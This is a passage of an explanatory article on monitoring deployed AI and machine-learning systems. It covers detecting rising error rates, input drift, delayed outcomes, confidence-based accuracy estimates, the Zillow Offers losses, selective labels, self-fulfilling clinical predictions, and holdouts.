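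When the error rate keeps changing, their method tracks its average since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a deterioration after a long period with few errors. If the refund agent errs at 2% for a year and then at 4%, the average takes another year to reach 3%. The betting score has the same problem. At a true error rate of 2%, it falls to about a thousandth of its value in a typical month, and the errors from a later fault must first reverse that fall.

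Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test at every point in time and act on the first alarm from any of them. For the refund score, this amounts to resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which is equivalent to a cumulative-sum chart. On a log scale, each wrong decision adds 0.69, each right one subtracts 0.031, and the sum never goes below zero. The guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will eventually occur, but the average number of reviews before it is at least as large as the alarm threshold. To average at least ten years between false alarms, the retailer would set the threshold at 48,000 instead of 20. An agent that errs 6% of the time would then reach it after about 900 reviews, or a little over two months.

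Later work has tried to shorten these delays. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a method with a shorter expected delay for greater harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026)Adds machine-made labels to the few true ones, after correcting them in the way described earlier for AI judges. The researchers monitored a language model answering multiple-choice questions, with one true label and 15 machine-made ones at each step, and made the questions harder from step 200. The average error passed the permitted level at step 280. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when using true labels alone.

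That is a modest gain for fifteen times as many labels as people had supplied, and the default setting allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. Better labels helped more, moving the alarm from about step 509 with the weakest labelling model to about step 450 with GPT-4.1. In a test on images, a monitor that used no true labels never raised the alarm during the experiment.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that measures how far each prediction misses, ranks that miss among those on earlier cases, and tracks the evidence that the ranks are no longer random. Podkopaev and Ramdas had criticised older monitors of this type for responding in much the same way to harmful and harmless slow drifts. WATCH addresses part of this problem by reweighting the earlier cases to resemble the current ones, so that an increase in a familiar kind of input doesn't count as evidence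 of a problem. The researchers tested this by introducing a harmless change in the mix of patients in medical spending data. WATCH raised no alarm, but the older monitor did, even though the predictions had become more reliable than required.

WATCH also quickly detected changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. On the medical data it needed 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, and it was more than three times as fast on two other datasets. Most of that advantage disappears if the organisation accepts an occasional false alarm. Among methods that limit only the average time between false alarms, WATCH needed 102 cases on the medical data and the competing method 111, and they were equally fast on bicycle rentals. The older monitor was as quick as WATCH throughout, so the benefit of the reweighting is fewer needless alarms. Earlier versions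 of the paper left a necessary assumption out of the main theorem. Prinster and colleagues have since added it, and say that it doesn't affect the experiments.

WATCH runs a separate monitor on the inputs to help find the cause of an alarm. Alarms from both monitors suggest that the inputs have moved too far from the model's training data. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the inputs look familiar but the right answers have changed, for example because customers have started sending AI-generated photos of smashed vases.

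In Li's comparison, a test based on betting also did better than the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the cumulative sum. Li tuned the Page–Hinkley test on 60 extra runs without any change, and it kept false alarms to 8% and 3% on the two datasets. But when a new version of the judge graded slightly more leniently, the Page–Hinkley test detected the change in only 8% and 40% of runs, compared with 97% and 83% for the betting test. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers inserted the change themselves and the true labels arrived immediately. A lender that waits a year to learn whether a loan was repaid would have to add that year to every delay given here.

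### Drift in the inputs

Inputs are available immediately and cost nothing to label, so many organisations watch them instead. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, note that changes in the inputs and in the model's predictions serve as proxies for its performance when true labels are missing. A common measure, long used in credit scoring, is the population stability index. It divides the cases into groups and compares each group's share now, a, with its share in a reference period, e:

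PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e).

A popular rule of thumb is that an index below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 is a major shift. If electronics rise from 20% to 50% of refund requests and clothing falls from 80% to 50%, the index is 0.3 × ln(0.5/0.2) + (−0.3) × ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.275 + 0.141 = 0.416, which is a major shift by this rule.

This reveals little about harm, as the table shows. The third row is a hypothetical case in which fake photos double the error rate on electronics to 12%, while customers return the same mix of products as before.

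| Change | PSI | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics rise from 20% to 50% after Christmas | 0.42 | Rises from 2% to 3.5% |
| Electronics fall back from 50% to 20% in spring | 0.42 | Falls from 3.5% to 2% |
| Fake photos, same mix of products | 0 | Rises from 2% to 3.2% |

The index is the same for the first two changes because the formula gives the same result when a and e are swapped. It measures how far the mix has moved, but doesn't account for which products the agent handles badly. The retailer could get a more useful figure by multiplying each product's share by its last known error rate. That would distinguish Christmas from spring, but it would still miss the fake photos. An index of the photos' features might detect them, if the fakes differ from real photos in something the retailer measures.

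Chance affects these measures too. With ten groups and only 100 cases in each of the two periods, the index averages about 0.18 when nothing has changed, so a small shop would often get a false sign of moderate drift. With large samples, significance tests can detect changes too small to matter. If the share of electronics goes from 20% to 21.5% between two months with 10,000 requests each, the difference will be highly significant on a standard test, but the shift would add seven or eight wrong decisions to the usual 200. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues place the judgement of whether a detectable change matters at the level of the business process, where people can see its effect on users and results.

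The index is still useful for deciding which cases to review. A value of 0.42 in the last week of December is a good reason to grade 200 extra electronics cases that week, and the grades will show whether the agent is getting more of them wrong.

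## What can be known before the true outcomes arrive?

Reviewers can grade a refund decision against the policy on the day the agent makes it. But they may have to wait weeks to learn whether a refused customer will dispute the card charge with their bank. Lenders wait longer, because a borrower can make payments for a year or more before defaulting. The time between a decision and its true label is called the label delay. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives typical delays of days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions.

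The system keeps making decisions while the true outcomes are pending. If card disputes take 90 days to come in, the refund agent makes 30,000 further decisions before the first month's results are complete. A fault that doubles its error rate from 2% to 4% would cause 600 extra errors in those decisions. With 400 cases a month, the three-sigma chart takes another 2.3 months on average to detect the doubling. A retailer that relied on complete outcomes alone would typically take more than five months to detect the fault, and the agent would make about 1,060 extra errors in that time.

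### Early outcomes

Some outcomes arrive sooner than others, and the retailer can use them to estimate the rest. Suppose the agent refuses 2,000 requests a month, and in past years 40% of the resulting card disputes arrived within 30 days, 75% within 60 and practically all within 90. At the end of April, the retailer has these figures:

| Month of refusal | Disputes so far | Share that has usually arrived | Estimated final number |
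|---|---|---|---|
| January | 150 | 100% | 150 |
| February | 117 | 75% | 156 |
| March | 72 | 40% | 180 |

The estimates rise from month to month, but the raw counts fall, so a dashboard that plotted only the counts would show an improvement. But the March estimate has a standard error of about 21 disputes (√72/0.4), so the increase could still be chance.

The method assumes that disputes keep arriving at the usual pace. If a bank adds a dispute button to its app, 60% might arrive within 30 days instead of 40%. A month that eventually produces 150 disputes would then have 90 after 30 days, and the retailer, still assuming 40%, would predict 225. Solozobov adds that early cases may be unrepresentative, because customers report the most easily recognised frauds first.

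### Checking a proxy against the later outcome

A proxy can give an even earlier indication. The retailer might count refused customers who complain within a week. To find out how well complaints predict disputes, it goes back to a month with complete outcomes. Suppose 100 of that month's 2,000 refused customers complained, and 60 of them later disputed the charge. Of the 1,900 who didn't complain, 90 disputed it. Only 40% of the 150 disputes came from customers who had complained, but the dispute rate was 60% among those customers and 4.7% among the rest. If 160 of the next month's 2,000 refused customers complain, the retailer can expect 160 × 60% + 1,840 × 4.7%, or about 183 disputes.

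It should test this formula on later months that it didn't use to calculate the rates. It should also check that the proxy changes when the outcome does. An order's price may predict which customers will dispute a refusal, but it won't change when the agent starts refusing valid claims.

A proxy that passes these tests can still fail once people try to improve it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the retailer rewards the refund team for reducing complaints, and the team makes the agent's refusals more soothing. Complaints fall from 100 to 40, and the formula predicts 117 disputes. If the refusals are as unfair as before and customers are just less inclined to write back, there will still be about 150 disputes. Solozobov notes that if a company uses an anomaly score in place of the true label, fraudsters will learn to produce transactions with low scores. The retailer therefore needs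 to recalculate the two dispute rates whenever another month's outcomes are complete, and should avoid using the proxy as a target for staff or for training the agent.

Several proxies together can be more informative than one. A team in the study by Leest and colleagues got too many false alarms, so it acted only when signals moved together, for example when an input had more missing values and the model's predictions also shifted. Combining signals helps less when they share a weakness. A second model can check the first by making the same decisions independently, but *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise even while predictions are consistently wrong.

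### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Many models attach a probability, or confidence, to each decision. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that 90% of the decisions it makes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. The average confidence of a calibrated model therefore estimates its accuracy without true labels. For three decisions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the expected accuracy is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8. The estimate becomes useful only over many cases.

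Confidence-based performance estimation extends this to separate kinds of error. Suppose the agent estimates the probability that each claim is valid, and pays the claim if that probability is at least 0.5. It pays three claims with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the expected number of wrong payments is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. It refuses two with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, so the expected number of wrongful refusals is 0.4. At $40 per wrong payment and $200 per wrongful refusal, the expected loss on the five claims is $104. The software company NannyML offers a tool for this, and its *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)* states that the estimates are accurate if the probabilities are well calibrated and there are enough cases. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theory. Two of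 its four authors work at NannyML.

Calibration has to be close, because a small gap between confidence and accuracy can hide a breach of the retailer's 3% error limit. An agent with an average confidence of 98% appears to have a 2% error rate, but if it is right only 96.5% of the time, its actual error rate is 3.5%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called average thresholded confidence, which doesn't assume that the model's probabilities are accurate. The retailer starts with, say, 1,000 graded decisions, of which 20 are wrong. It finds the confidence below which exactly 20 of the 1,000 decisions fall, perhaps 0.62. These needn't be the 20 wrong ones. If 350 of the next month's 10,000 decisions have a confidence below 0.62, the retailer estimates an error rate of 3.5%. In tests on images and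 text, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method can work even if the model is overconfident, as long as the relationship between low confidence and errors stays the same in the new cases.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to predict where the first will make large errors. The second model can be quite inaccurate, because it only has to separate likely large errors from the rest. The method uses labelled data to choose a cut-off above which few cases are false positives. In live use, a sequential test like Podkopaev and Ramdas's tracks the share of cases above the cut-off. The test's limit on false alarms holds if false positives don't become more common after launch.

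The researchers tested the method on American census data, with models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained each model on one state's 2014 data and then used it to make predictions for the other states and Puerto Rico over five years. The method detected 48% of the shifts that increased the error rate, and only about 2% of its alarms were false. The older test, with predicted errors substituted for true ones, detected 1%. The researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, however small, so some of the missed shifts may not have mattered. Still, a retailer couldn't take a lack of alarms as evidence that its model was performing well.

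### How the estimates have fared in later tests

In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) compared confidence-based methods on three public collections of chest X-rays. They trained models to recognise three conditions, then estimated each model's accuracy on new images from the collection it was trained on and on images from the other two. The estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on the training collection and about 5 points on the others. Confidence-based performance estimation did much worse at estimating the share of positive diagnoses that were right.

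The researchers also changed the data deliberately. They trained a model on images in which white bars usually accompanied the disease, then tested it on images in which that link was weaker or reversed. The methods detected the decline in accuracy but underestimated it. All of them performed poorly when the researchers changed how common the disease was.

Language models give a similar signal, since they assign a probability to each possible next word fragment. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) measured how widely nine small models spread these probabilities while answering maths and science questions. It trained a simple classifier on one easy and one hard set of questions, then used it to estimate accuracy on eight unseen sets. The average error ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. Average thresholded confidence, applied to the best of these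 signals, was slightly more accurate overall, with a typical error of about 8 points.

Open-ended conversations were harder. For these, the researchers used an AI judge's scores as the standard and estimated the average score for each of 11 kinds of request. The estimates closely tracked the judge's scores for four of the nine models, but for the other five the correlation could have been due to chance. Doing well on the maths and science questions didn't guarantee doing well here. The signal can also shift when someone edits the prompt or the answer format, even if the answers are as good as before.

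Better calibration can reduce these errors. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a calibration method on languages that weren't used to fit it. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 points with the method and 14 points with the models' raw probabilities.

An estimate that may be off by 5 points can't show whether the retailer is within its 3% limit. The estimate might be closer for an agent that is nearly always right, but the retailer would have to confirm that on its own graded cases. These methods are better suited to ranking groups of cases. If estimated accuracy is much lower for furniture than for clothing, reviewers know to check furniture first.

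### What unlabelled data cannot show

All of these methods would fail on the AI-generated photos of smashed vases. Suppose the agent pays 1,000 such claims at launch and another 1,000 a year later, all with a confidence of 0.95, but 950 of the first group are genuine and only 700 of the second. If the fakes can't be told apart from real photos, any method that uses only the photos, payments and confidences must give the same estimate both times, however many claims it has. A method that correctly estimated a 5% error rate at launch would still estimate 5% a year later, when the true rate is 30%.

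Garg and colleagues prove that, even with complete knowledge of the old cases and the new inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs without assumptions about the change that specify how those inputs relate to the right answers. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimation methods commonly assume this relation, P(y | x), stays the same. Multiplying each product's share of requests by its last known error rate relies on the same assumption.

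They also show that a method that is right for one kind of change must be wrong for another. For example, a crude agent might pay whenever a customer describes an item as broken. At launch, 20% of items are broken. Customers report 80% of those as broken, and also 10% of the intact ones, so 24% of requests mention breakage and 8% of all requests lead to a wrong payment. Later, 38% of requests mention breakage. If such messages have become more common but each is as likely to be true as before, wrong payments rise to 12.7% of requests. If a new courier is breaking more parcels and customers still report the same shares of broken and intact items as broken, 40% of items are broken and wrong payments fall to 6% of requests. The retailer can't tell from the messages alone which of these has happened.

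Experimental results are consistent with the theory. Solozobov used 590,540 online card transactions, altered some of them to simulate drift, and monitored the inputs, the model's scores and its uncertainty. These proxies detected every change that affected the inputs but missed every change that affected only the link between inputs and fraud. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar limitation with maths questions. Estimates that adjusted only for visible differences were too optimistic, and the error was larger when the logic of the questions had changed than when only details such as the numbers had.

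The remedy is to get some true labels sooner. The retailer could have a courier collect the items from 200 random damage claims a month and have the warehouse inspect them, which would expose fake photos within days. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) finds that the error in its estimates may grow steadily over time, and recommends collecting labels when the estimates become too uncertain. Lenders can't learn early whether loans will be repaid, but they can limit how many loans a new model approves before the first results arrive.

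### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website known for its automated home valuations, started buying homes in 2018. Under the name Zillow Offers, it made owners a cash offer, carried out light repairs and resold the home. In a letter to shareholders, chief executive Rich Barton wrote that the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. The true outcome for each offer was the resale price, which Zillow learned only after that delay.

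Zillow's quarterly reports show how quickly its exposure grew. In the second quarter of 2021, it bought 3,805 homes and sold 2,086. In the third, it bought 9,680 and sold 3,032. It ended that quarter with 9,790 homes and contracts to buy another 8,172. At the third quarter's pace, it would buy between 9,700 and 19,400 homes before learning what the first of them were worth.

Some information was available sooner. A company in Zillow's position can watch asking prices, recent sales nearby, how long its own homes take to sell and how many owners accept its offers. These are all proxies, and some are ambiguous. For example, more acceptances may mean that owners like the service or that the offers are too high. The homes Zillow sold in the summer were also a poor guide to its new purchases, because it had bought many of them months earlier, when prices were lower.

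On October 18, 2021, Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of renovations. On November 2 it announced it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home it held, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. Barton said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

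The purchases, the write-down and Barton's explanation are on record, but the cause is disputed. Many commentators blamed an algorithm, while the Wall Street Journal reported later that November that Zillow had deliberately raised its offers to catch up with competitors. If so, part of the loss came from the rules that turned forecasts into offers, and even a perfect forecast would not have prevented that part. Zillow's published accounts don't separate losses caused by the forecasts from losses caused by the rules. Its larger rival Opendoor kept buying in the same market, which suggests that falling behind on prices wasn't inevitable that autumn, but Opendoor lost $928 million in one quarter a year later.

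The write-down was also an estimate made before the outcomes were known. In February 2022, Zillow reported that it was selling the remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had projected in November, though its home-buying segment still lost $881 million in 2021.

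## How can outcomes be judged when the system's own decisions shape them?

An AI workflow's decisions can alter the evidence needed to judge them, leaving some outcomes unknown however long an organisation waits. A lender that refuses an applicant won't learn whether that person would have repaid. A hospital that treats a patient after a warning won't learn whether the patient would have got worse without treatment.

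### Outcomes missing for refused cases

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will fail to appear only if a judge releases them. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample. The same problem arises in lending. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that wanted to compare machine learning with its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer had approved someone the model would have refused, but there were no records for people an officer had refused and the model would have approved.

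Suppose a lender's model approves 8,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 320 of them (4%) default. A proposed new model would also approve 8,000, but it would refuse 500 of the current borrowers, of whom 70 defaulted, and approve 500 people whom the current model refused. The other 7,500 borrowers account for 250 defaults, so the new model's total could be anything from 250 to 750. It would have fewer defaults than the current model if fewer than 70 of the 500 new borrowers (14%) defaulted, but the lender can't tell whether they would, because its repayment records cover only people who received loans. Appeals reveal a few wrongful refusals, but only among people who appeal.

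### Approving a few refusals at random

The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants whom the model would refuse. Suppose the lender picks 100 of the 2,000 refused applicants at random and gives them loans on the usual terms. By the end of those loans, 15 borrowers have defaulted. The estimated default rate among refused applicants is 15%, with a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85/100), or 3.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 22%. The default rate among applicants the model approves is 4%, so the model does pick out riskier applicants.

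The lender can now also estimate what share of would-be defaulters the model catches. If 15% of the 2,000 refused applicants would have defaulted, that is 300 people. Another 320 defaulted among those approved, so the model catches about 48% of all would-be defaulters, with a range of 33% to 58%. It also refuses about 1,700 people who would have repaid.

Refusing them may still make business sense. If a repaid loan earns $300 and a default loses $3,000, the lender breaks even at a default rate of 300/3,300, or 9.1%. At 15% it loses $195 a loan on average, so the experiment's 100 loans cost it $19,500. Because the range for the default rate starts at 8%, which is below break-even, the lender can't rule out a small profit from lending to all 2,000. People just below the cut-off probably default less often than the rest of the group, and they are the ones a new cut-off would affect. The lender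 could approve a larger share of them in the experiment and weight each result to account for the applicant's chance of selection.

D'Amour points out that lending to someone who defaults hurts the lender, while wrongly refusing a loan hurts the applicant. Only the default leaves a record, so a lender that monitors only recorded outcomes sees its own losses but not the applicants'.

### Learning from differences between decision makers

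When people make the decisions, some are more lenient than others, and Lakkaraju and colleagues use this difference in a method they call contraction. Suppose two loan officers are each randomly assigned 1,000 applications. The lenient one approves 900, of whom 54 default, and the strict one approves 800, of whom 36 default. To test a model, an analyst takes the lenient officer's 900 borrowers and removes the 100 the model rates riskiest. If 30 of those 100 defaulted, 24 defaults remain among 800 loans, so the model would have done better than the strict officer while approving the same number of people. The lender can learn this without making any extra loans. The method depends on random or near-random assignment of cases, and it can't evaluate the approval of applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

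D’Amour explains a related result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who studied bail decisions made with and without AI advice. In the lending version, the lender splits 10,000 applications at random and shows officers the model's advice in only half of them:

| | Applications | Approved | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers without advice | 5,000 | 4,000 | 160 | 3,840 |
| Officers with advice | 5,000 | 4,100 | 150 | 3,950 |

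The random split puts about the same number of would-be defaulters in each half, although nobody knows what that number is. Officers with advice therefore let through 10 fewer defaulters and refused 110 fewer people who would have repaid. The difference of 110 is probably real, but the difference of 10 could easily be due to chance. The trial gives only a range for how the model would do without any officer, although combining both halves gives a narrower range than either half alone.

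### Adjusting for who got approved

When an organisation has no random variation in its decisions, analysts can try to correct statistically for how those decisions affect which outcomes are seen. One common method estimates each case's chance of approval and weights approved cases by the inverse of that chance, as in risk-weighted sampling, so that they also represent similar refused cases. Suppose 1,000 applicants have short credit histories, officers approve 500, and 40 of those default. Each approved case counts double, which gives an estimate of 80 defaults if all 1,000 had been approved.

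That is right only if the refused half resembles the approved half. If officers phoned employers, refused people whose jobs looked insecure and never recorded the calls, perhaps 20% of the refused applicants would have defaulted. The true total would then be 40 + 100 = 140. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded facts makes evaluations misleading. The method also fails if officers refuse some kinds of applicant every time, because there are then no similar approved applicants from which to estimate their default rate. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), it is rarely reasonable to assume that every kind of applicant is sometimes approved.

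More recent statistical work makes the trade-off explicit but doesn't remove it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers partial answers for cases where the decision maker may have seen information that isn't in the records. To give exact estimates, it has to assume that the records explain who was approved and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. If an organisation randomly selects a few applicants it would otherwise refuse and approves them, both assumptions hold for the group it selects from.

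### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A decision can also change the outcome that the system predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not drop.

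Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment, and the treatment prevents it in 40 of them. Only 20 of the flagged patients then develop low blood pressure, so the model appears to be right 20% of the time. If the treatment had no effect, the model would appear to be right 60% of the time. The model therefore appears less accurate when the treatment prevents more cases, and Balcarcel and colleagues fear that clinicians will lose trust in it and stop using it.

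Researchers call this influence of predictions on outcomes performativity. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. A traffic forecast can invalidate itself in the same way when drivers avoid a road because of a predicted jam. Other predictions help bring about what they predict. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them, but finds that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

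### How an accurate model can do harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how this happens with a hypothetical cancer clinic. The clinic gives palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the clinic decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model correctly gives them a poor outlook, and the clinic stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The clinic now withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped and continues to give it to those it doesn't help.

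Some invented figures show what a monitor would report:

| | Slow-growing tumours: survivors per 100 | Fast-growing tumours: survivors per 100 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: clinic treats everyone | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| After: clinic treats slow-growing tumours only | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

The model's area under the curve rises from 0.65 to 0.75 when twenty more patients die. The extra deaths are all among people with a poor predicted outlook, so they make the predictions look better.

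van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, a rise or fall in this measure does indicate harm or benefit, but which one depends on who gets the treatment and what the clinic did before:

| The model's users treat | Before the model | If the area under the curve rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
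| Patients with a poor outlook | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

The proof assumes the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to judge a model after the fact, when it went into use without a proper trial. They also suggest that a low score, such as the Epic Sepsis Model's at Michigan, could partly reflect successful treatment, but they don't test this.

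Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is no better as a sign of safety. In the example, the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. An alarm on calibration would have gone off, but it would also have gone off if a new treatment had raised survival to 60%. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated both before and after launch only if it changes no treatment, or changes treatment only where that has no effect. An organisation that wants its system to improve outcomes should therefore expect calibration to shift, and has to look at the outcomes themselves, such as the fall in survivors at the clinic from 110 to 90 out of 200.

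The deeper mistake was to predict who would live longest when the clinic needed to know whom radiotherapy would help. Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both recommend models that estimate a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. These models need data from randomised trials, or observational data without important unrecorded differences between patients, and many organisations have neither.

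### What retraining does to the errors

Teams often respond to poor results by retraining the model on recent data, which reflects the model's own decisions. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their example, a hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model, trained on data from 2015 to 2020, estimates a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. For the next five years the hospital denies these patients the machine, and they die. A model retrained on data from those years then estimates their chance at 0%. If the technology improves in the meantime, these patients don't benefit, and the hospital's data don't show that they could have.

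Retraining can also remove a warning that works. In the blood pressure example, suppose clinicians act on any predicted risk above 30%. The original model predicts a 60% risk for the flagged patients, but a model retrained on the treated patients predicts only 20%, because that is the share of them who got worse. The retrained model stops flagging patients with the same signs, clinicians stop treating them early, and the share who get worse goes back up to 60%.

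*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. This would help where many uninfluenced cases remain. But there are no such cases among the transplant patients after 2020, so the hospital would keep the old estimate of 9% and continue refusing them.

Researchers have also studied when repeated retraining converges. Earlier results guaranteed convergence if the model has little influence on the data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that suitably constrained retraining can converge even when the model's influence is very strong, provided the data also contain what Hardt calls a stable signal. But retraining can converge on a bad result, as with the ECMO model, which settles at 0% and has that figure confirmed by each further round.

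### Holdouts and staged rollouts

An organisation can measure how its decisions affect outcomes by keeping a holdout, a randomly chosen share of cases in which it does not act on the system's decision. Suppose a retailer's model flags 10,000 customers as likely to leave. The retailer sends a voucher to 9,000 of them, chosen at random, and 20% of those leave. Of the 1,000 without a voucher, 30% leave. Without a holdout, the retailer would conclude that the model is right about only 20% of the customers it flags. With a holdout, the retailer can see that the model is right about roughly 30% of them and that the voucher keeps about 10 in every 100, give or take 3. However, the retailer also loses about 100 customers who would have stayed if they had received a voucher.

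In three of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held, teams reported that their system's actions hid the outcomes they needed. Teams at a financial technology company and an online retailer kept holdouts. The financial technology team called its holdout "control traffic", for which the model makes predictions that nobody acts on. At a bank and an industrial technology company, regulation and business risk ruled out holdouts. The industrial team considered a missed case much worse than a false alarm, so it was reluctant to ignore predictions on purpose. Instead, it asked affected customers whether its interventions had been appropriate. The bank's team also wanted customer feedback, but the product had no way to collect it.

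Cost was another obstacle to using holdouts, which could have helped teams attribute changes in sales to a model. Experiments were expensive because the effects teams looked for were small. If the voucher reduced departures only from 20% to 19.5%, the retailer would need about 100,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some teams preferred to spend the time developing models.

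In a staged rollout, everyone eventually gets the system. A hospital group might introduce a warning model on ten wards this spring and ten in the autumn, choosing at random which go first, and compare the two groups over the summer. A before-and-after comparison is weaker because staffing, policies and patients change over the same months. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This measures the effect of using the model, including whether anyone acts on its advice, whereas control traffic also measures whether the predictions are right.

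Trials that randomize whole wards need many more patients than trials that randomize individuals, because patients on the same ward share doctors and routines, which makes their outcomes correlated. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.05, 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 336 independent ones (2,000/(1 + 99 × 0.05)). Balcarcel and colleagues add that a trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

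### Monitoring without a holdout

Hospitals that can't withhold a model's advice can still monitor the model using patients whom clinicians chose not to treat, since no treatment altered their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows when this is valid. The hospital has to compare patients with the same predicted risk, because untreated patients are mostly low-risk and the model's overall accuracy among them means little. It also needs either records of everything that affects both the treatment decision and the outcome, or a bias from unrecorded facts that stays constant over time.

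Their simulations show that trust in a model can delay the alarm. If clinicians treat nearly everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, hardly any high-risk patients remain in the monitored group, so a decline in the model's performance that mainly affects those patients takes much longer to detect. Detection also gets worse if clinicians sense the decline and rely more on their own unrecorded observations. In the worst case tested, when both changes came at once, the chance of an alarm dropped by 30%. Continual retraining also delayed alarms, though after small changes this was often because retraining had already repaired the model.

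*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six cumulative-sum charts for monitoring a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians can book a follow-up appointment after five days or discharge the patient without one. The charts track three measures: the share of correct predictions overall, the same share within groups of patients, and whether the model is overconfident about any group. Each measure has one chart for ordinary data and another for data in which chance partly decides who gets an appointment.

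A seventh, naive chart ignored the effect of the appointments. It was the fastest to detect a decline that affected all patients, but only because the appointments had already made the model's warnings look worse before the decline began. In other simulations it was among the slowest. Of the charts that corrected for the appointments, the one for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect a decline. Randomised data helped when the decline affected patients with an appointment, who were less common in ordinary practice, but slowed detection when it affected patients without one.

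For this case the researchers favour the overconfidence chart on ordinary data. It needs no experiment, but it assumes that the records capture the clinicians' reasons. It can also raise an alarm about a model that was overconfident from the start, so the hospital would have to check for that before launch. All these results come from simulations in which the researchers knew the truth, but a hospital can't confirm from its own records that clinicians acted only on what was recorded.

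### When withholding a decision is ethical

The case for a holdout is strongest while nobody knows whether the system helps. If a hospital introduces an untested warning model on half its wards, patients on the other wards may not be missing any benefit, because the model could be useless or harmful. Once good evidence shows that the warnings save lives, it is hard to defend keeping a ward without them to get cleaner data. Feng and colleagues (2022) mention randomly withholding a model's recommendations, but only "when it is deemed ethical".

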